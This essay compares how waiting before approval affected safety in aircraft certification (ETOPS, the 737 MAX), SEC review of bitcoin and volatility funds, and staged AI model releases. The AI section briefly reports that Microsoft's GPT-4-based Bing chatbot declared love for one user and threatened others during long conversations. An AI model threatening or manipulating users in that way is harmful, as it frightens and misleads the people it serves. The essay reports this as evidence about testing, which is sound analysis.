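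The 777's tests included 3,000 cycles on an engine, each representing one flight, and 1,000 flights by a complete aircraft. The FAA chose 3,000 because 99% of the problems that had caused shutdowns on earlier ETOPS aircraft had appeared within that many cycles. DeSantis reports that the 777 also flew for a total of 24 hours on one engine, as much as the 767 had in its first five years of ETOPS service. The programme added nine months to certification and took 120,000 hours of FAA staff time, about three times as much as for any other aircraft.

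Pilots and passenger groups objected that tests could not replace daily use. One Air Canada pilot asked whether anyone wanted to take a new aircraft to its limits "when the paint is still wet". European regulators compromised by allowing 120-minute flights at first and 180-minute flights after 20,000 hours of service, or 50,000 for the General Electric engine, which was a new design. Those hours were too few to prove much about the shutdown rate. Even 50,000 engine-hours without a shutdown would show only that the rate was below 0.06 per 1,000 engine-hours, three times the limit for 180-minute flights.

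The FAA reported in the Federal Register (2003) that each of the 777's three engine types went at least its first year in service without a shutdown. Shutdown rates then peaked at 0.018 per 1,000 engine-hours for Pratt & Whitney, 0.021 for General Electric and 0.016 for Rolls-Royce. Only General Electric's exceeded the limit of 0.02, and only for a month. Both of Pratt & Whitney's early shutdowns came from plastic shipping caps that workers had left in oil lines while installing an upgrade.

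Engineers still discovered significant design problems in all three engines after approval, and the FAA worried that the new process had failed. It then found that most of the early failures could have been predicted from the test engines. Inspectors who took those engines apart had recorded the worn or damaged parts but classed them as minor deviations, and nobody had investigated how they might get worse. In 2003 the FAA made a full inspection and analysis compulsory. It also dropped the requirement for 1,000 test flights and asked for longer ones, because fewer than a tenth of the original flights had lasted two hours or more.

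### What service found that tests did not

Another Boeing aircraft, the 737 Next Generation (737NG), shows the value of waiting. It had passed many of the 777's tests but not the 1,000-flight test, so the FAA asked for 15,000 engine-hours of service instead of 250,000. The fleet reached that total in April 1998 without a shutdown. On May 9, before the FAA had finished its assessment, an engine shut down in flight. There were five more shutdowns by the end of July. The six shutdowns had three causes.

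A record of 15,000 hours without a shutdown was weak evidence that the shutdown rate was within the limit, since it was consistent with a rate of up to 0.2 per 1,000 hours, four times the limit.

| | 737NG | 777 |
|---|---|---|
| Service required before approval | 15,000 engine-hours, though the FAA waited for over 300,000 | None |
| Serious engine problems in testing | None | Several, which Boeing had to fix before approval |
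| Highest shutdown rate per 1,000 engine-hours | 0.085, against a limit of 0.05 | 0.016 to 0.021, against a limit of 0.02 |
| Approval | For 120 minutes, about a year after entering service | For 180 minutes, before entering service with Pratt & Whitney engines and in October 1996 with the others |

The FAA's *Special Conditions* (2003) proposal concluded that 1,000 test flights would probably not have found the 737NG's faults either, because the first shutdown came only after about 30,000 engine-hours across many aircraft. It added that an engine can pass every test and still be unreliable. But the FAA thought it could have kept ETOPS flights safe even if it had approved the 737NG earlier, because Boeing's reporting system identified the causes quickly enough for the agency to order changes.

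The comparison is somewhat unfair to the 737NG. Engines are 6 to 16 times as likely as average to shut down during take-off, and the 737 usually makes shorter flights than the 777, so it takes off more often for each hour in the air. The 737NG fleet also grew so fast that new shutdowns occurred before engineers could fix the causes of earlier ones. The smaller 777 fleet was easier to manage, which is the advantage of a slow launch.

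Engines that took either route have similar long-term shutdown rates. GE (2005) reports 0.003 shutdowns per 1,000 hours for a later version of the 777's General Electric engine. The PW4000 that had lost Pratt & Whitney the Qantas order eventually reached 0.0026 on the 767, according to Aviation Week's *Pratt & Whitney's PW4000 engine operating on the Boeing 767*. These figures cover different engines and perhaps different periods, so the small gap between them means little, but both are far below the limit of 0.02.

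The crash record, which people often cite, is weaker evidence than it sounds. DeSantis found no ETOPS flight lost to a danger the rules were meant to prevent, and Boeing (2011) counted more than 7 million ETOPS flights by its aircraft since 1985. Suppose every flight lasted eight hours and was always three hours from an airport, and the engines only just met the reliability requirement for 180-minute approval. The chance of one engine failing and the other independently failing during the diversion would be about 1 in 50 million per flight, so 7 million flights would probably include no such case.

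The ETOPS record supports replacing most of a waiting period with demanding tests, as long as someone follows up on small anomalies and keeps monitoring after approval. The current rules, in the FAA's *Appendix K*, still let manufacturers qualify through 250,000 engine-hours of service but also offer two other methods.

### Five years with the 737 MAX

Boeing applied to certify the 737 MAX in January 2012 and received approval in March 2017, a normal length of time for a modified aircraft. A Lion Air MAX crashed in Indonesia on October 29, 2018, and an Ethiopian Airlines MAX crashed on March 10, 2019.

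In both crashes, a sensor wrongly indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high, so a program called MCAS pushed it down. When the pilots pulled the nose up, MCAS pushed it down again. The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines changed how the aircraft handled in some manoeuvres.

FAA pilots had tested MCAS in flight, according to the FAA page *How Does the FAA Certify Aircraft?*. But for most of the five years, MCAS was a milder system that worked only at high speed and could move the horizontal stabiliser on the tail by 0.6 degrees. In 2016 Boeing extended it to low speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees at a time, so the final version was under review for about a year. The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that the FAA's flight-test staff knew about this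 change, but that key certification engineers and the officials who decided on pilot training did not.

Boeing had tested how pilots would respond if MCAS activated by mistake. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that these tests did not simulate the sensor failure, which also set off several other alarms. Boeing had assumed that pilots would recognise the problem and react correctly within seconds. A House of Representatives committee reported in 2020 that one of Boeing's test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012, and had judged the result catastrophic. In 2015 a Boeing engineer asked in an email whether MCAS was vulnerable to the failure of a single sensor.

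As with the 777's worn engine parts, some of the evidence already existed and nobody followed it up. Another year of the same review might not have led anyone to do so, but a few days of simulator tests with a false sensor reading and all the alarms might have been enough.

After the first crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots of the procedure for stopping unwanted stabiliser movements. In December 2018 its analysts estimated that, if MCAS was not corrected, the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The estimate assumed that only 1 crew in 100 would fail to cope. The FAA let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on new software.

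The estimate of fifteen crashes over several decades, in an eventual fleet of nearly 5,000 aircraft, averages about one every two or three years. Fewer than 400 were in service at the time, so the estimate implied only about a 1% chance of another crash by the date of the Ethiopian one. The agency may have been very unlucky, but the assumption about pilots was more likely far too optimistic.

### What the grounding found

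Regulators around the world grounded the MAX in March 2019, and the FAA lifted its order 20 months later, in November 2020. During that time, airlines carried no passengers on the aircraft, but engineers, pilots and inspectors looked for faults.

In June 2019, FAA pilots using a simulator found that a failure in a flight-control computer could also push the nose down, and that a pilot might not recover quickly enough. A review found wiring bundles so close together that a short circuit could move the stabiliser. Workers found debris in the fuel tanks of stored aircraft. Boeing changed MCAS so that it would compare both sensors, activate only once per event, and never overpower the pilot. The FAA also required simulator training, which Boeing had tried to avoid because it would have made the MAX more expensive for airlines to adopt.

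A longer review of the design could not have prevented the next serious accident. In January 2024 a panel blew out in flight from an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 that was only a few months old. The NTSB found that factory workers had left out the four bolts meant to hold the panel in place.

### Certification since the crashes

The FAA took much longer to certify the later versions. It certified the smallest, the MAX 7, on August 3, 2026, more than eight years after its first flight. Digital Journal's *US regulators grant long-awaited Boeing 737 MAX 7 certificate* (2026), an AFP report, attributes much of the delay to requirements Congress introduced after the crashes. The FAA certified the MAX 10 on October 20, and Vasile (2026), in *FAA Certifies 737 MAX 10*, expects deliveries to begin in 2027.

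Some of the extra time went into fixing a known hazard. If pilots left the engine's anti-icing system on in dry air, it could overheat the engine inlet and cause pieces to break off. Boeing asked the FAA to approve the MAX 7 before it had a permanent solution, but withdrew the request after the panel blew out. The MAX 8 and MAX 9 had the same problem and kept flying, with a limit on how long pilots could use the system. The delay therefore protected future MAX 7 passengers, but people on the older versions still depended on pilots remembering to turn the system off.

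The delay also held up improvements to aircraft already in service. In 2022 Congress required every MAX to have an extra check on the sensor readings that had wrongly activated MCAS, and a way for pilots to silence false warnings. Airlines have three years to fit them, starting from the FAA's certification of the MAX 10, which triggered the requirements across the fleet (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*). Each month of delay to the MAX 10 therefore moved the deadline for more than a thousand other aircraft back by a month.

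Boeing's next large aircraft, the 777X, is still awaiting certification. It first flew in January 2020, and Boeing had planned to deliver it that year. A German trade report, *Boeing meldet neue Verzögerungen bei der 777X*, attributes the latest delay to the aircraft's General Electric engines, which have not yet been approved. In November 2026, Aviation Week's *Where Is The Boeing 777X?* reported that certification was heading for another delay. Testing has already found at least one serious fault. In 2024, Boeing stopped test flights after a part that helps connect an engine to the aircraft broke, and it found cracks in the same part on other test aircraft.

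### New aircraft and old ones

Newer generations of airliner have much better safety records. Airbus's accident statistics show roughly 3 fatal accidents per million flights for the first jets of the 1950s and 1960s. The rate is about 0.7 for the second generation, 0.2 for the third, which introduced digital cockpit displays, and 0.1 for the fourth, whose computers stop pilots from exceeding safe limits. Better airports, training and air traffic control account for some of the improvement. Older aircraft often end up with poorer airlines, which makes their recent records look worse.

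Certification became more demanding over the same decades, so it may explain some of the improvement, but the figures do not isolate the effect of time spent in review. The MAX was among the newest aircraft, and it crashed twice in well under a million flights, a rate more than ten times that of the third generation.

There is less evidence on how risk changes as a new model ages, because most models have too few crashes to show a pattern. The Airbus A320, the first fourth-generation jet, had three fatal crashes in its first four years, partly because crews misunderstood its automation. The 777 flew for 18 years before a passenger died in a crash.

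Engine shutdowns are more common than crashes, but their early rates can also mislead. Four months after the A320 entered service, its engines had a rate of 0.14 shutdowns per 1,000 hours, seven times the 180-minute limit. A year later the rate was below the limit. According to the FAA's 1994 document, there had been only two shutdowns in two years. The first produced a high rate because the fleet had flown so few hours. The rate fell as the fleet flew more, though the engines may have been equally reliable throughout.

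### When slow approval keeps old equipment flying

If newer aircraft are safer, delaying them leads to more deaths. The ETOPS rules, for example, required twin-engine aircraft to be able to suppress a cargo fire for as long as it took to reach an airport, but older four-engine aircraft could cross the same oceans without that protection. DeSantis quotes a pilot who would rather be in a 777 with one engine shut down than in a four-engine DC-8 with a cargo fire and no way to detect or extinguish it.

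The argument that slow certification makes aircraft less safe is strongest for small private aircraft. The average American single-engine piston aircraft is more than 40 years old, and many still have their original instruments. For years, owners of home-built aircraft could buy modern digital displays for much less than the certified versions cost, because uncertified equipment did not need FAA approval. Critics often mention the angle-of-attack indicator, which warns the pilot that the wing is about to stall. Loss of control, often after a stall, is the leading cause of fatal accidents in small aircraft.

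The FAA has responded with several reforms. It simplified approval for these indicators in 2014 and extended a similar approach to other optional safety equipment in 2016. In 2017, new rules for small aircraft, which Congress had ordered in 2013, replaced detailed design requirements with safety goals. In 2025, the FAA expanded the category of light aircraft that manufacturers can sell without a type certificate if they declare that the design meets an industry standard.

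It is harder to show that faster approval saves lives. In 2010 the NTSB compared small aircraft with digital displays to similar ones with traditional dials. The digital group had fewer accidents overall but a higher rate of fatal ones. Owners flew these aircraft on longer trips and more often in bad weather, and some pilots had too little training on the displays. New equipment can therefore fail to improve safety if pilots take more risks with it or do not understand it.

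The record of home-built aircraft also suggests that removing certification altogether would be dangerous. The NTSB found that they made up about 10% of the American private fleet in 2011 but had 21% of its fatal accidents. Some of that difference must come from the pilots and the kinds of flying they do, but the builders' freedom to use new equipment was not enough to close the gap. The case for quick approval is stronger for an extra warning device than for a new engine or flight-control system. If the warning device fails, the pilot still has the original instruments, but there may be no backup for the engine or flight controls.

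## Does delay at securities regulators protect investors?

Engineers can find many of an aircraft's faults in testing, but a financial product's faults mostly appear after people have put money into it, so a securities regulator that delays one usually has only documents and market prices to study. The SEC kept funds that hold bitcoin off American stock exchanges for more than ten years. Evidence about bitcoin built up in that time, but a court ruling ended the wait, and it is hard to tell whether the delay benefited investors.

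### Three clocks

Congress put a 20-day wait in the Securities Act of 1933 to give investors time to read and think, because salesmen in the boom of the 1920s had pressed people to commit before they could study what they were buying. This kind of delay can help even if nobody learns anything new about the product, because it gives information the company already has time to reach investors. It does little for people who never read the documents. Companies that prefer to wait for the SEC's staff add a clause that stops the 20 days from running out.

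A stock exchange that wants to list a new kind of product may also have to change its own rules, which requires the SEC's approval. The U.S. Code's *Registration, responsibilities, and oversight of self-regulatory organizations* gives the SEC 45 days from publication of the proposal, which it can extend to 90. If the SEC opens formal proceedings, it has 180 days, which it can extend to 240. If it misses the deadline, the rule change takes effect, so the SEC cannot block a product by ignoring the proposal.

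After a refusal, the exchange can apply again, which starts a new 240-day period, and the SEC can refuse again. The SEC can therefore keep a product off the exchange indefinitely while meeting every deadline.

### A decade of bitcoin funds

Shares of an exchange-traded fund trade on a stock exchange, like those of a company. Large trading firms can exchange shares for the fund's assets or their value in cash, or vice versa, which keeps the share price close to what the assets are worth. A "spot" bitcoin fund holds bitcoin itself, while a bitcoin futures fund holds contracts to buy or sell bitcoin at a set price on a later date.

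Cameron and Tyler Winklevoss, early bitcoin investors, filed to register the first spot bitcoin fund in 2013. The exchange Bats BZX did not apply to list it until June 2016, according to Dechert's *SEC Again Rejects Winklevoss Proposal for Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Product*. The SEC rejected the application on March 10, 2017, the 239th of the 240 days it had to decide. Its Federal Register notice gave March 11 as the final deadline.

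The SEC's reason was that the exchange could not guard against manipulation. The SEC wanted the exchange to have agreements to share trading information with large, regulated bitcoin markets, but believed all the large markets were unregulated. No improvement to the fund could have met this objection.

The SEC refused more than 20 further proposals from 2018 to March 2023, according to *Statement on the Approval of Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* by Gary Gensler, the SEC's chair at the time of approval. But it let bitcoin futures funds start trading in October 2021. Grayscale, which ran a large bitcoin trust, applied to turn it into an exchange-traded fund. The SEC refused on June 29, 2022, the 233rd day, and Grayscale sued the same day, according to Baker McKenzie's *DC Circuit Hands Victory to Grayscale and Future of Spot Bitcoin ETFs* (2023).

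Grayscale won in August 2023. In *Grayscale Investments, LLC v. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Neomi Rao (2023) wrote that the SEC had failed to explain why it treated similar products differently. The listing exchanges for both kinds of fund had the same agreement with the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), where bitcoin futures trade. Grayscale had presented evidence, which the SEC did not dispute, that spot and futures prices were 99.9% correlated. When the SEC approved the futures funds, it accepted that the CME could detect manipulation that began in the spot market, and it doubted this only when Grayscale applied.

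The court did not order the SEC to approve the fund, so the agency could have refused again with better reasons. Instead, it approved 11 proposals on January 10, 2024. Trading in the new funds' shares reached $4.6 billion on the first day, according to MFDF's *SEC Approves Spot Bitcoin Exchange-Traded Products* (2024).

### What changed the decision

The SEC's official explanation, in *Self-Regulatory Organizations; NYSE Arca, Inc.; The Nasdaq Stock Market LLC* (2024), is that the evidence had improved. The SEC compared CME futures prices with bitcoin prices on the trading platforms Coinbase and Kraken from March 2021 to October 2023. Hourly price changes had a correlation of at least 98.4%. The SEC concluded that manipulation of the spot price would probably also affect CME futures prices, so the CME could detect it.

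Most of this evidence already existed when the SEC last refused a spot fund, in March 2023, about three-quarters of the way through the period. Gensler, who voted for approval, cited the court's ruling as the main change in circumstances. Commissioner Hester Peirce, in *Out, Damned Spot! Out, I Say!*, called it the "only material change" and wrote that the SEC could have approved the funds years earlier by applying its usual standard for commodity funds.

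Commissioner Caroline Crenshaw thought the SEC should have kept refusing. In *Statement Dissenting from Approval of Proposed Rule Changes*, she pointed out that the correlation was weaker over shorter periods and that many manipulation schemes last only minutes. In the SEC's figures, the correlation for one-minute price changes was about 77%, and 68% in the worst three months. The square of a correlation measures how much of their variation two series share, so spot and futures prices shared about 97% of their variation from hour to hour but only about 59% from minute to minute.

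This is a good objection to the SEC's reasoning, but it also weakens the case for the futures funds the agency had already approved. Futures prices depend on spot prices, so anyone who manipulates the spot market can hurt investors in both spot and futures funds.

Evidence against bitcoin also accumulated during the years of waiting. Crenshaw cites an analysis of 157 trading platforms, which found that 51% of their reported daily bitcoin trading was probably fake. The additional evidence on both sides did not settle the argument.

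### Two faster gatekeepers

The futures prices in the SEC's analysis existed because another American regulator had let bitcoin futures trade almost immediately. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) allows self-certification, in which an exchange declares that a new contract complies with the law and can start trading it as early as the next business day. Two exchanges, CME and Cboe, certified their bitcoin futures on December 1, 2017, after weeks of talks with CFTC staff. Both had opened trading by December 18.

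Bitcoin reached almost $20,000 in December 2017 and lost more than 80% of its value within a year. But the bitcoin futures market kept working, and trading grew from $737 million in December 2017 to $44.6 billion in December 2021, according to Rao's opinion.

In March 2017 the SEC refused the Winklevoss fund because bitcoin had no large regulated market. The market that eventually resolved this objection opened nine months later, with very little formal review. The SEC, like a country that waits for others to try a drug first, relied on another regulator to go ahead. If the CFTC had also waited for a large regulated market, neither agency would have had the data.

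Canada approved a spot fund, the Purpose Bitcoin ETF, in February 2021, almost three years before the United States did. As in the United States, a ruling helped make this possible. In 2019 a panel of the Ontario Securities Commission overruled staff who had blocked an earlier bitcoin fund. In June 2022 investors withdrew about half of the Purpose fund's bitcoin within days, and the fund was able to pay them.

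That was useful evidence that a fund could store bitcoin and repay investors under pressure, but it didn't show whether the bitcoin price was being manipulated, which would distort it for Canadian funds, American trusts and everyone else at the same time. Peirce thought the SEC should have been reassured by the funds abroad, but the SEC's 2024 reasoning relied on American futures prices.

### Counting losses on both sides

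The simplest way to judge the SEC's refusals is to calculate how much someone who bought bitcoin on the day of each decision would have gained or lost. The prices below are approximate.

| SEC decision | Bitcoin price that day | Price a year later | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused Winklevoss fund, March 2017 | $1,200 | $9,000 | +650% |
| Refused it again, July 2018 | $8,000 | $10,000 | +25% |
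| Refused VanEck fund, November 2021 | $64,000 | $17,000 | −73% |
| Refused Grayscale fund, June 2022 | $20,000 | $30,000 | +50% |
| Approved spot funds, January 2024 | $46,000 | $95,000 | +107% |

The SEC gave essentially the same reason for all four refusals. One refusal would have saved a buyer from losing nearly three-quarters of the investment within a year, and the other three would have made the buyer miss a gain. The SEC's review was no better in 2021 than in 2022. The agency does not try to predict prices, and Gensler described it as "merit neutral".

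The funds' record since approval has the same problem. In October 2026, *Average Bitcoin ETF Investor Back in Profit Since January* (Karanja, 2026) reported that the price of bitcoin had risen above the $81,722 that the average holder had paid. By December 5 it was far below the average purchase price, according to *How Far Underwater Are Bitcoin ETF Investors After the Latest Crash?* (Daodu, 2026). The funds went from a success to a failure for their average investor in two months because the price of bitcoin fell.

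As of October, the average buyer had paid nearly 80% more than bitcoin's price on the day of the approval, so much of the money must have arrived after the price rose. A longer review would not have stopped investors from buying at high prices.

Defects in a bitcoin fund include a share price that strays from the value of the fund's assets, a loss of those assets, and hidden costs. Losses that match a fall in bitcoin's price are not a defect, because the fund is meant to follow that price. The SEC's delay prolonged the first kind of defect. While Grayscale's trust was unlisted, it could not let investors redeem their shares continuously, so nothing kept the share price in line with the value of its bitcoin. For years the shares cost more than the bitcoin behind them, and from early 2021 they cost less. An investor who bought at a 20% premium and sold at a 30% discount would have lost 42%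 even if bitcoin's price had not changed.

Grayscale estimated that the discount was costing its investors more than $4 billion. Much of this loss was temporary, because the discount nearly disappeared when the trust became an exchange-traded fund. Investors who sold before then lost money, but their buyers gained it. Annual fees were a clearer loss, since the trust charged 2% while the fund BlackRock launched in 2024 charged 0.25%.

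Other Americans kept bitcoin on trading platforms, some of which failed. About $8 billion of customers' money was missing when the platform FTX collapsed in November 2022. Owners of shares in a regulated fund would not have been exposed to FTX through those shares. But many of FTX's customers lived abroad or wanted to bet with borrowed money, and would probably have used it even if American exchanges had listed a bitcoin fund. No one can say how much of the loss the SEC could have prevented by approving such a fund.

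The delay may also have protected people who owned no bitcoin. Crenshaw noted that FTX's collapse had little effect on wider markets, and asked whether the new funds would let the next crypto crisis spread to those markets. The funds have since come under some strain, with investors withdrawing a record $7.88 billion from American crypto funds in November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Spot Crypto ETFs Record $7.88 Billion in November Outflows* (2026). If a crisis did spread, much of the damage would fall on people who had never bought a fund, and a count of fund investors' losses would leave it out.

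### A fault that needed a rare day

Inverse volatility products had a defect that took years to appear. The VIX is an index of how much traders expect American share prices to move. These products gained value when VIX futures fell and lost value when those futures rose. Credit Suisse launched the best known, XIV, in November 2010. On February 5, 2018, the VIX more than doubled, and XIV lost 96% of its value. Credit Suisse closed it that month.

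The danger came from how the products adjusted their bets at the end of each day. Suppose a fund has $100 and bets $100 against VIX futures. If the futures rise by 50%, the fund loses $50, and its bet has grown to $150. To cut the bet to match its remaining $50, it has to buy $100 of futures. Its own purchase pushes the price up further and adds to its losses. This matters little for a small fund, but by 2018 investors had put billions of dollars into such products.

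A longer review would probably not have revealed this risk. XIV had been on sale for about 1,800 trading days before it collapsed. If a collapse happens on average once in 1,800 trading days, a 240-day review, which contains about 165 trading days, has only about a 9% chance of including one. Even 1,800 trading days without a collapse were weak evidence of safety. By the rule of three, they were consistent with collapses as often as every 600 trading days, or about once every two and a half years. A wait before launch also could not have shown how the products would behave once they had grown so large.

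A reviewer could have found much of the problem with a simple calculation. In reconstructed figures for the October 1987 crash, an early version of the VIX roughly quadrupled in one day. Applying even a third of that rise to VIX futures would have shown XIV losing everything. Credit Suisse knew that a collapse was possible, and its prospectus warned that the product's expected long-term value was zero. The information was available on the first day, but the 1933 Act's approach of giving buyers time to read it did not protect them.

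### The shorter route since 2025

In September 2025 the SEC stopped reviewing many crypto funds case by case. Under the SEC's *Order Granting Accelerated Approval of Proposed Rule Changes* (2025), an exchange can list a fund that holds commodities, including crypto tokens, without a separate rule change if each commodity passes one of three tests:

- It trades on a market that shares surveillance information with the exchange.
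- Its futures have traded for at least six months on a regulated exchange that shares such information.
- An existing exchange-traded fund has at least 40% of its assets exposed to it.

These funds no longer have to go through a review of up to 240 days. Goodwin's *Crypto and Commodity-Based ETPs Poised to Boom* (2025) says the change removed the mechanism the SEC had used for years to block crypto funds. Katten's *Setting the Generic Standard* points out that a fund's registration statement still has to take effect. Inverse and leveraged funds cannot skip the review.

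The six-month test is a better kind of delay than a queue because people are trading the futures in the meantime. But the test does not require much trading or a study of how closely the futures follow the spot price. An exchange could self-certify a contract that few people use, and a fund holding the same token could qualify six months later.

Funds holding the tokens solana, litecoin and HBAR started trading on October 28, 2025, during a government shutdown. Their sponsors had waited out the 20-day period, so the funds did not need a final decision from SEC staff, most of whom were on leave. Funds based on more obscure tokens have followed, including one based on INJ that Nasdaq listed on November 5, 2026, according to NewsBTC's *Nasdaq Lists Canary's Staked INJ ETF, Adding Another Route to Altcoin Exposure* (2026). In October, Mauck (2026) reported in *Crypto ETFs Already Go Far Beyond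 Bitcoin* that the SEC had begun to ask whether its rules are adequate for the newer funds.

Investors in the newer funds have also lost money. *The Average Ethereum ETF Buyer Is Down 28%* (Daodu, 2026) reports that investors in funds holding ether, the second-largest cryptocurrency, paid an average price of about $3,200. These losses are no better evidence against quick approval than the bitcoin losses, because the SEC approved the first ether funds in 2024, before it created the short route.

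### Do busy reviewers miss more?

Companies' accounts offer a better measure of harm than share prices. If a company later has to correct its published figures, a reviewer might have caught the error. *Unexpected SEC Resource Constraints and Comment Letter Quality* (Ege, Glenn and Robinson, 2020) found that SEC staff wrote worse comments on annual reports when an unexpected surge of share offerings and mergers kept them busy. This suggests that reviewers' attention matters, but it doesn't show that longer reviews help, since an overworked reviewer can take longer and still notice less.

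The 2025 shutdown would allow a more direct test of whether waiting itself improves disclosure. Some companies went public on the 20-day clock without waiting for staff to return, while others joined the long queue for staff comments. If waiting helps, the companies that spent longest in the queue should later make fewer corrections than similar companies reviewed at normal speed. If only the staff's work helps, only the companies that skipped part of the review should make more corrections.

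The test would need several years of accounts, and the companies that chose the 20-day clock may have differed from the rest to begin with. Early share prices are not a substitute for those accounts. Shares in Navan, a travel software company that used the 20-day clock, fell 20% on their first day of trading, but investors may just have thought they were too expensive.

### An FDA for finance

Eric Posner, a law professor, and Glen Weyl, an economist, proposed a stricter gatekeeper in *An FDA for Financial Innovation* (2013). A government agency would have to approve new financial products before anyone could sell them. It would judge whether people were likely to use a product more for insurance or for gambling. The agency would approve a contract that lets a farmer fix the price of next year's wheat, but reject one that mainly lets people bet against each other, even if its sellers described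 it honestly.

American futures exchanges once faced a similar requirement. They had to show the CFTC that a new contract served an economic purpose, until Congress introduced self-certification in 2000. XIV would probably have failed the Posner-Weyl test, and so might bitcoin funds. The standard would provide the protection, so refusing a product after a week would be as effective as refusing it after a decade.

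One objection is that insurance and gambling often depend on each other. A farmer can lock in a price only if somebody takes the other side of the trade, and that person is often a speculator. The agency would also have to predict how people would use a new product. Bitcoin futures let bitcoin owners protect themselves against a fall in price, but in 2017 they could have looked like pure gambling.

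Peirce objects to this kind of judgement altogether. In a dissent from an earlier bitcoin refusal, which Crowdfund Insider's *Dissent* republished, she called "merit regulation" dangerous territory for which the SEC was "ill-equipped". Crenshaw worries that investors may take SEC approval as a sign of protections that do not exist. Investors would be more likely to make that mistake if the agency approved products for their social value.

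Limiting a product's size at first would avoid some of the guesswork. The agency could see who was buying it and why before allowing it to grow. A limit would also have helped with inverse volatility products, which became more dangerous as more people bought them.

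## How have AI releases been delayed or staged so far?

Until June 2026, American AI developers decided for themselves when to release a model, so most delays so far have been voluntary. Much of the evidence about these delays comes from the developers, who had an interest in how the delays were perceived.

| Model and dates | Kind of delay | Length | Stated purpose | What came of it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
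| GPT-2, February–November 2019 | Staged release, smallest version first | Nine months | To watch for misuse and let others prepare | OpenAI found no strong evidence of misuse |
| GPT-4, August 2022–March 2023 | Testing before release | Seven months | To find and reduce harmful behaviour | OpenAI trained the model to refuse more dangerous requests |
| Various models in the EU and UK, 2018–2026 | Launch lag, or no release | Varies (71 days in one case) | Mostly to comply with data protection law | A count of the delays, but no measure of harm |
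| Claude Mythos Preview, April–June 2026 | Restricted release | Nine weeks | To let organisations repair their software first | Thousands of serious flaws found, but few of those in open-source software fixed |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June 12–July 1, 2026 | Withdrawal after a government order | 19 days | National security | Anthropic added a safeguard against one method of misuse |
| GPT-5.6, June 26–July 8, 2026 | Restricted release at the government's request | 12 days | Security testing | Unclear |
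| Astra, from August 2026 | Partial pause in development and a slower release | Unclear | To deal with possibly "critical" hacking ability | OpenAI changed its safety practices and began rewriting its safety framework |

### GPT-2 in four sizes

GPT-2, which OpenAI announced in February 2019, could continue any text a user gave it. OpenAI worried that people would use it to mass-produce fake news, spam and abuse, so at first it published only the smallest of four versions, with 124 million parameters. It published the version with 355 million in May, the one with 774 million in August and the full model, with 1.5 billion, in November.

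Outside researchers studied the models between these steps. A team at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the models' news stories. The average score was 6.07 out of 10 for the May version, 6.72 for the August one and 6.91 for the largest. OpenAI cited the small final increase as a reason to release the largest model. It also built a detector that recognised that model's text about 95% of the time, but considered it too unreliable to use alone. OpenAI monitored online forums too, where it saw people discussing misuse but found no strong evidence that they had tried it.

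That last finding is weak. People ran GPT-2 on their own computers, so OpenAI had no record of what they generated and relied on what they said about it in public. Each stage also tested a weaker model than the next one, so it couldn't reveal harms that only the next one could cause. If a harm had appeared, OpenAI could have held back the larger versions but could not have recalled the smaller ones. In August, two recent Brown University graduates published their own model of the same size as the largest GPT-2, so by the end OpenAI was withholding little that wasn't already available.

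### Seven months of testing GPT-4

OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on March 14, 2023. Before the release, more than 50 outside experts tried to get dangerous answers out of the model, and OpenAI used their findings to train it to refuse such requests. OpenAI reported that the released version was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content. This delay resembles a drug trial more than a drug review because OpenAI spent most of it producing evidence, although GPT-4, unlike a drug, changed as the results came in.

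Some members of the public had been using GPT-4 for five weeks by then without knowing it, because Microsoft had built a version into its search engine, Bing, on February 7. In long conversations, the chatbot declared its love for one user and threatened others. Microsoft said it had not expected people to chat for so long, and ten days after the launch it limited conversations to five turns.

Microsoft had adapted the model for Bing, so this was an imperfect test of OpenAI's work. But the fault depended on how people used the product, and if Gans's argument about learning by doing is right, laboratory tests will miss faults of that kind.

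### Mythos Preview and Project Glasswing

In April 2026 Anthropic withheld a model, Claude Mythos Preview, from general release because it considered the model too dangerous. Anthropic (2026) described it as better than all but the most skilled humans at finding and exploiting flaws in software. The company gave the model to organisations such as Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation so that they could repair their own software before attackers had a comparable model. The programme, Project Glasswing, began on April 7 and soon had about 50 partners. About 150 more organisations joined later, according to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group.

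This delay was meant to give other people time to prepare, so it depended on them finishing the repairs.

Anthropic's May 22 update, *Project Glasswing* (2026), reports more than 10,000 flaws that Anthropic or its partners rated high or critical in severity. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found two versions earlier with an older Claude model.

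Progress was slower with open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain. Anthropic scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects, and the model flagged 6,202 flaws as high or critical severity. People had checked 1,752 of these and confirmed 1,094 as real and serious. Anthropic had told maintainers about 530 serious flaws, of which they had patched 75. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly because they could not keep up.

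Anthropic pointed out that maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, so many patches were probably still on the way. But the number of patches was still low after almost five months. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026), a check by the security company VulnCheck, counted 26,153 findings, of which Anthropic had reported about 2,500 to maintainers. Anthropic's public ledger listed 202 as fixed, while its dashboard listed 421, and Garrity could not reconcile the two. Even if the higher figure is right, maintainers had fixed only about a sixth of the reported flaws. The dashboard's count of fixes had grown by roughly 22 a week since May, when it stood at 97. At that pace, clearing the open reports would take more than a year and a half.

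Some of those reports matter less than Anthropic suggested. Of the flaws that both Claude and the maintainers rated, Claude rated 91.5% as high or critical, while the maintainers gave only 51.3% those ratings. The security expert Bruce Schneier also distrusts the figures. In *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update*, he calls the programme "a fantastic PR move" and complains that Anthropic will not release the details.

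The ledger leaves out the flaws that partners found and fixed in their own products, which are an important part of the benefit. A company can fix its own code without first convincing a volunteer. In three weeks, business customers used Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model already on general sale, to patch more than 2,100 flaws.

### How big was the jump?

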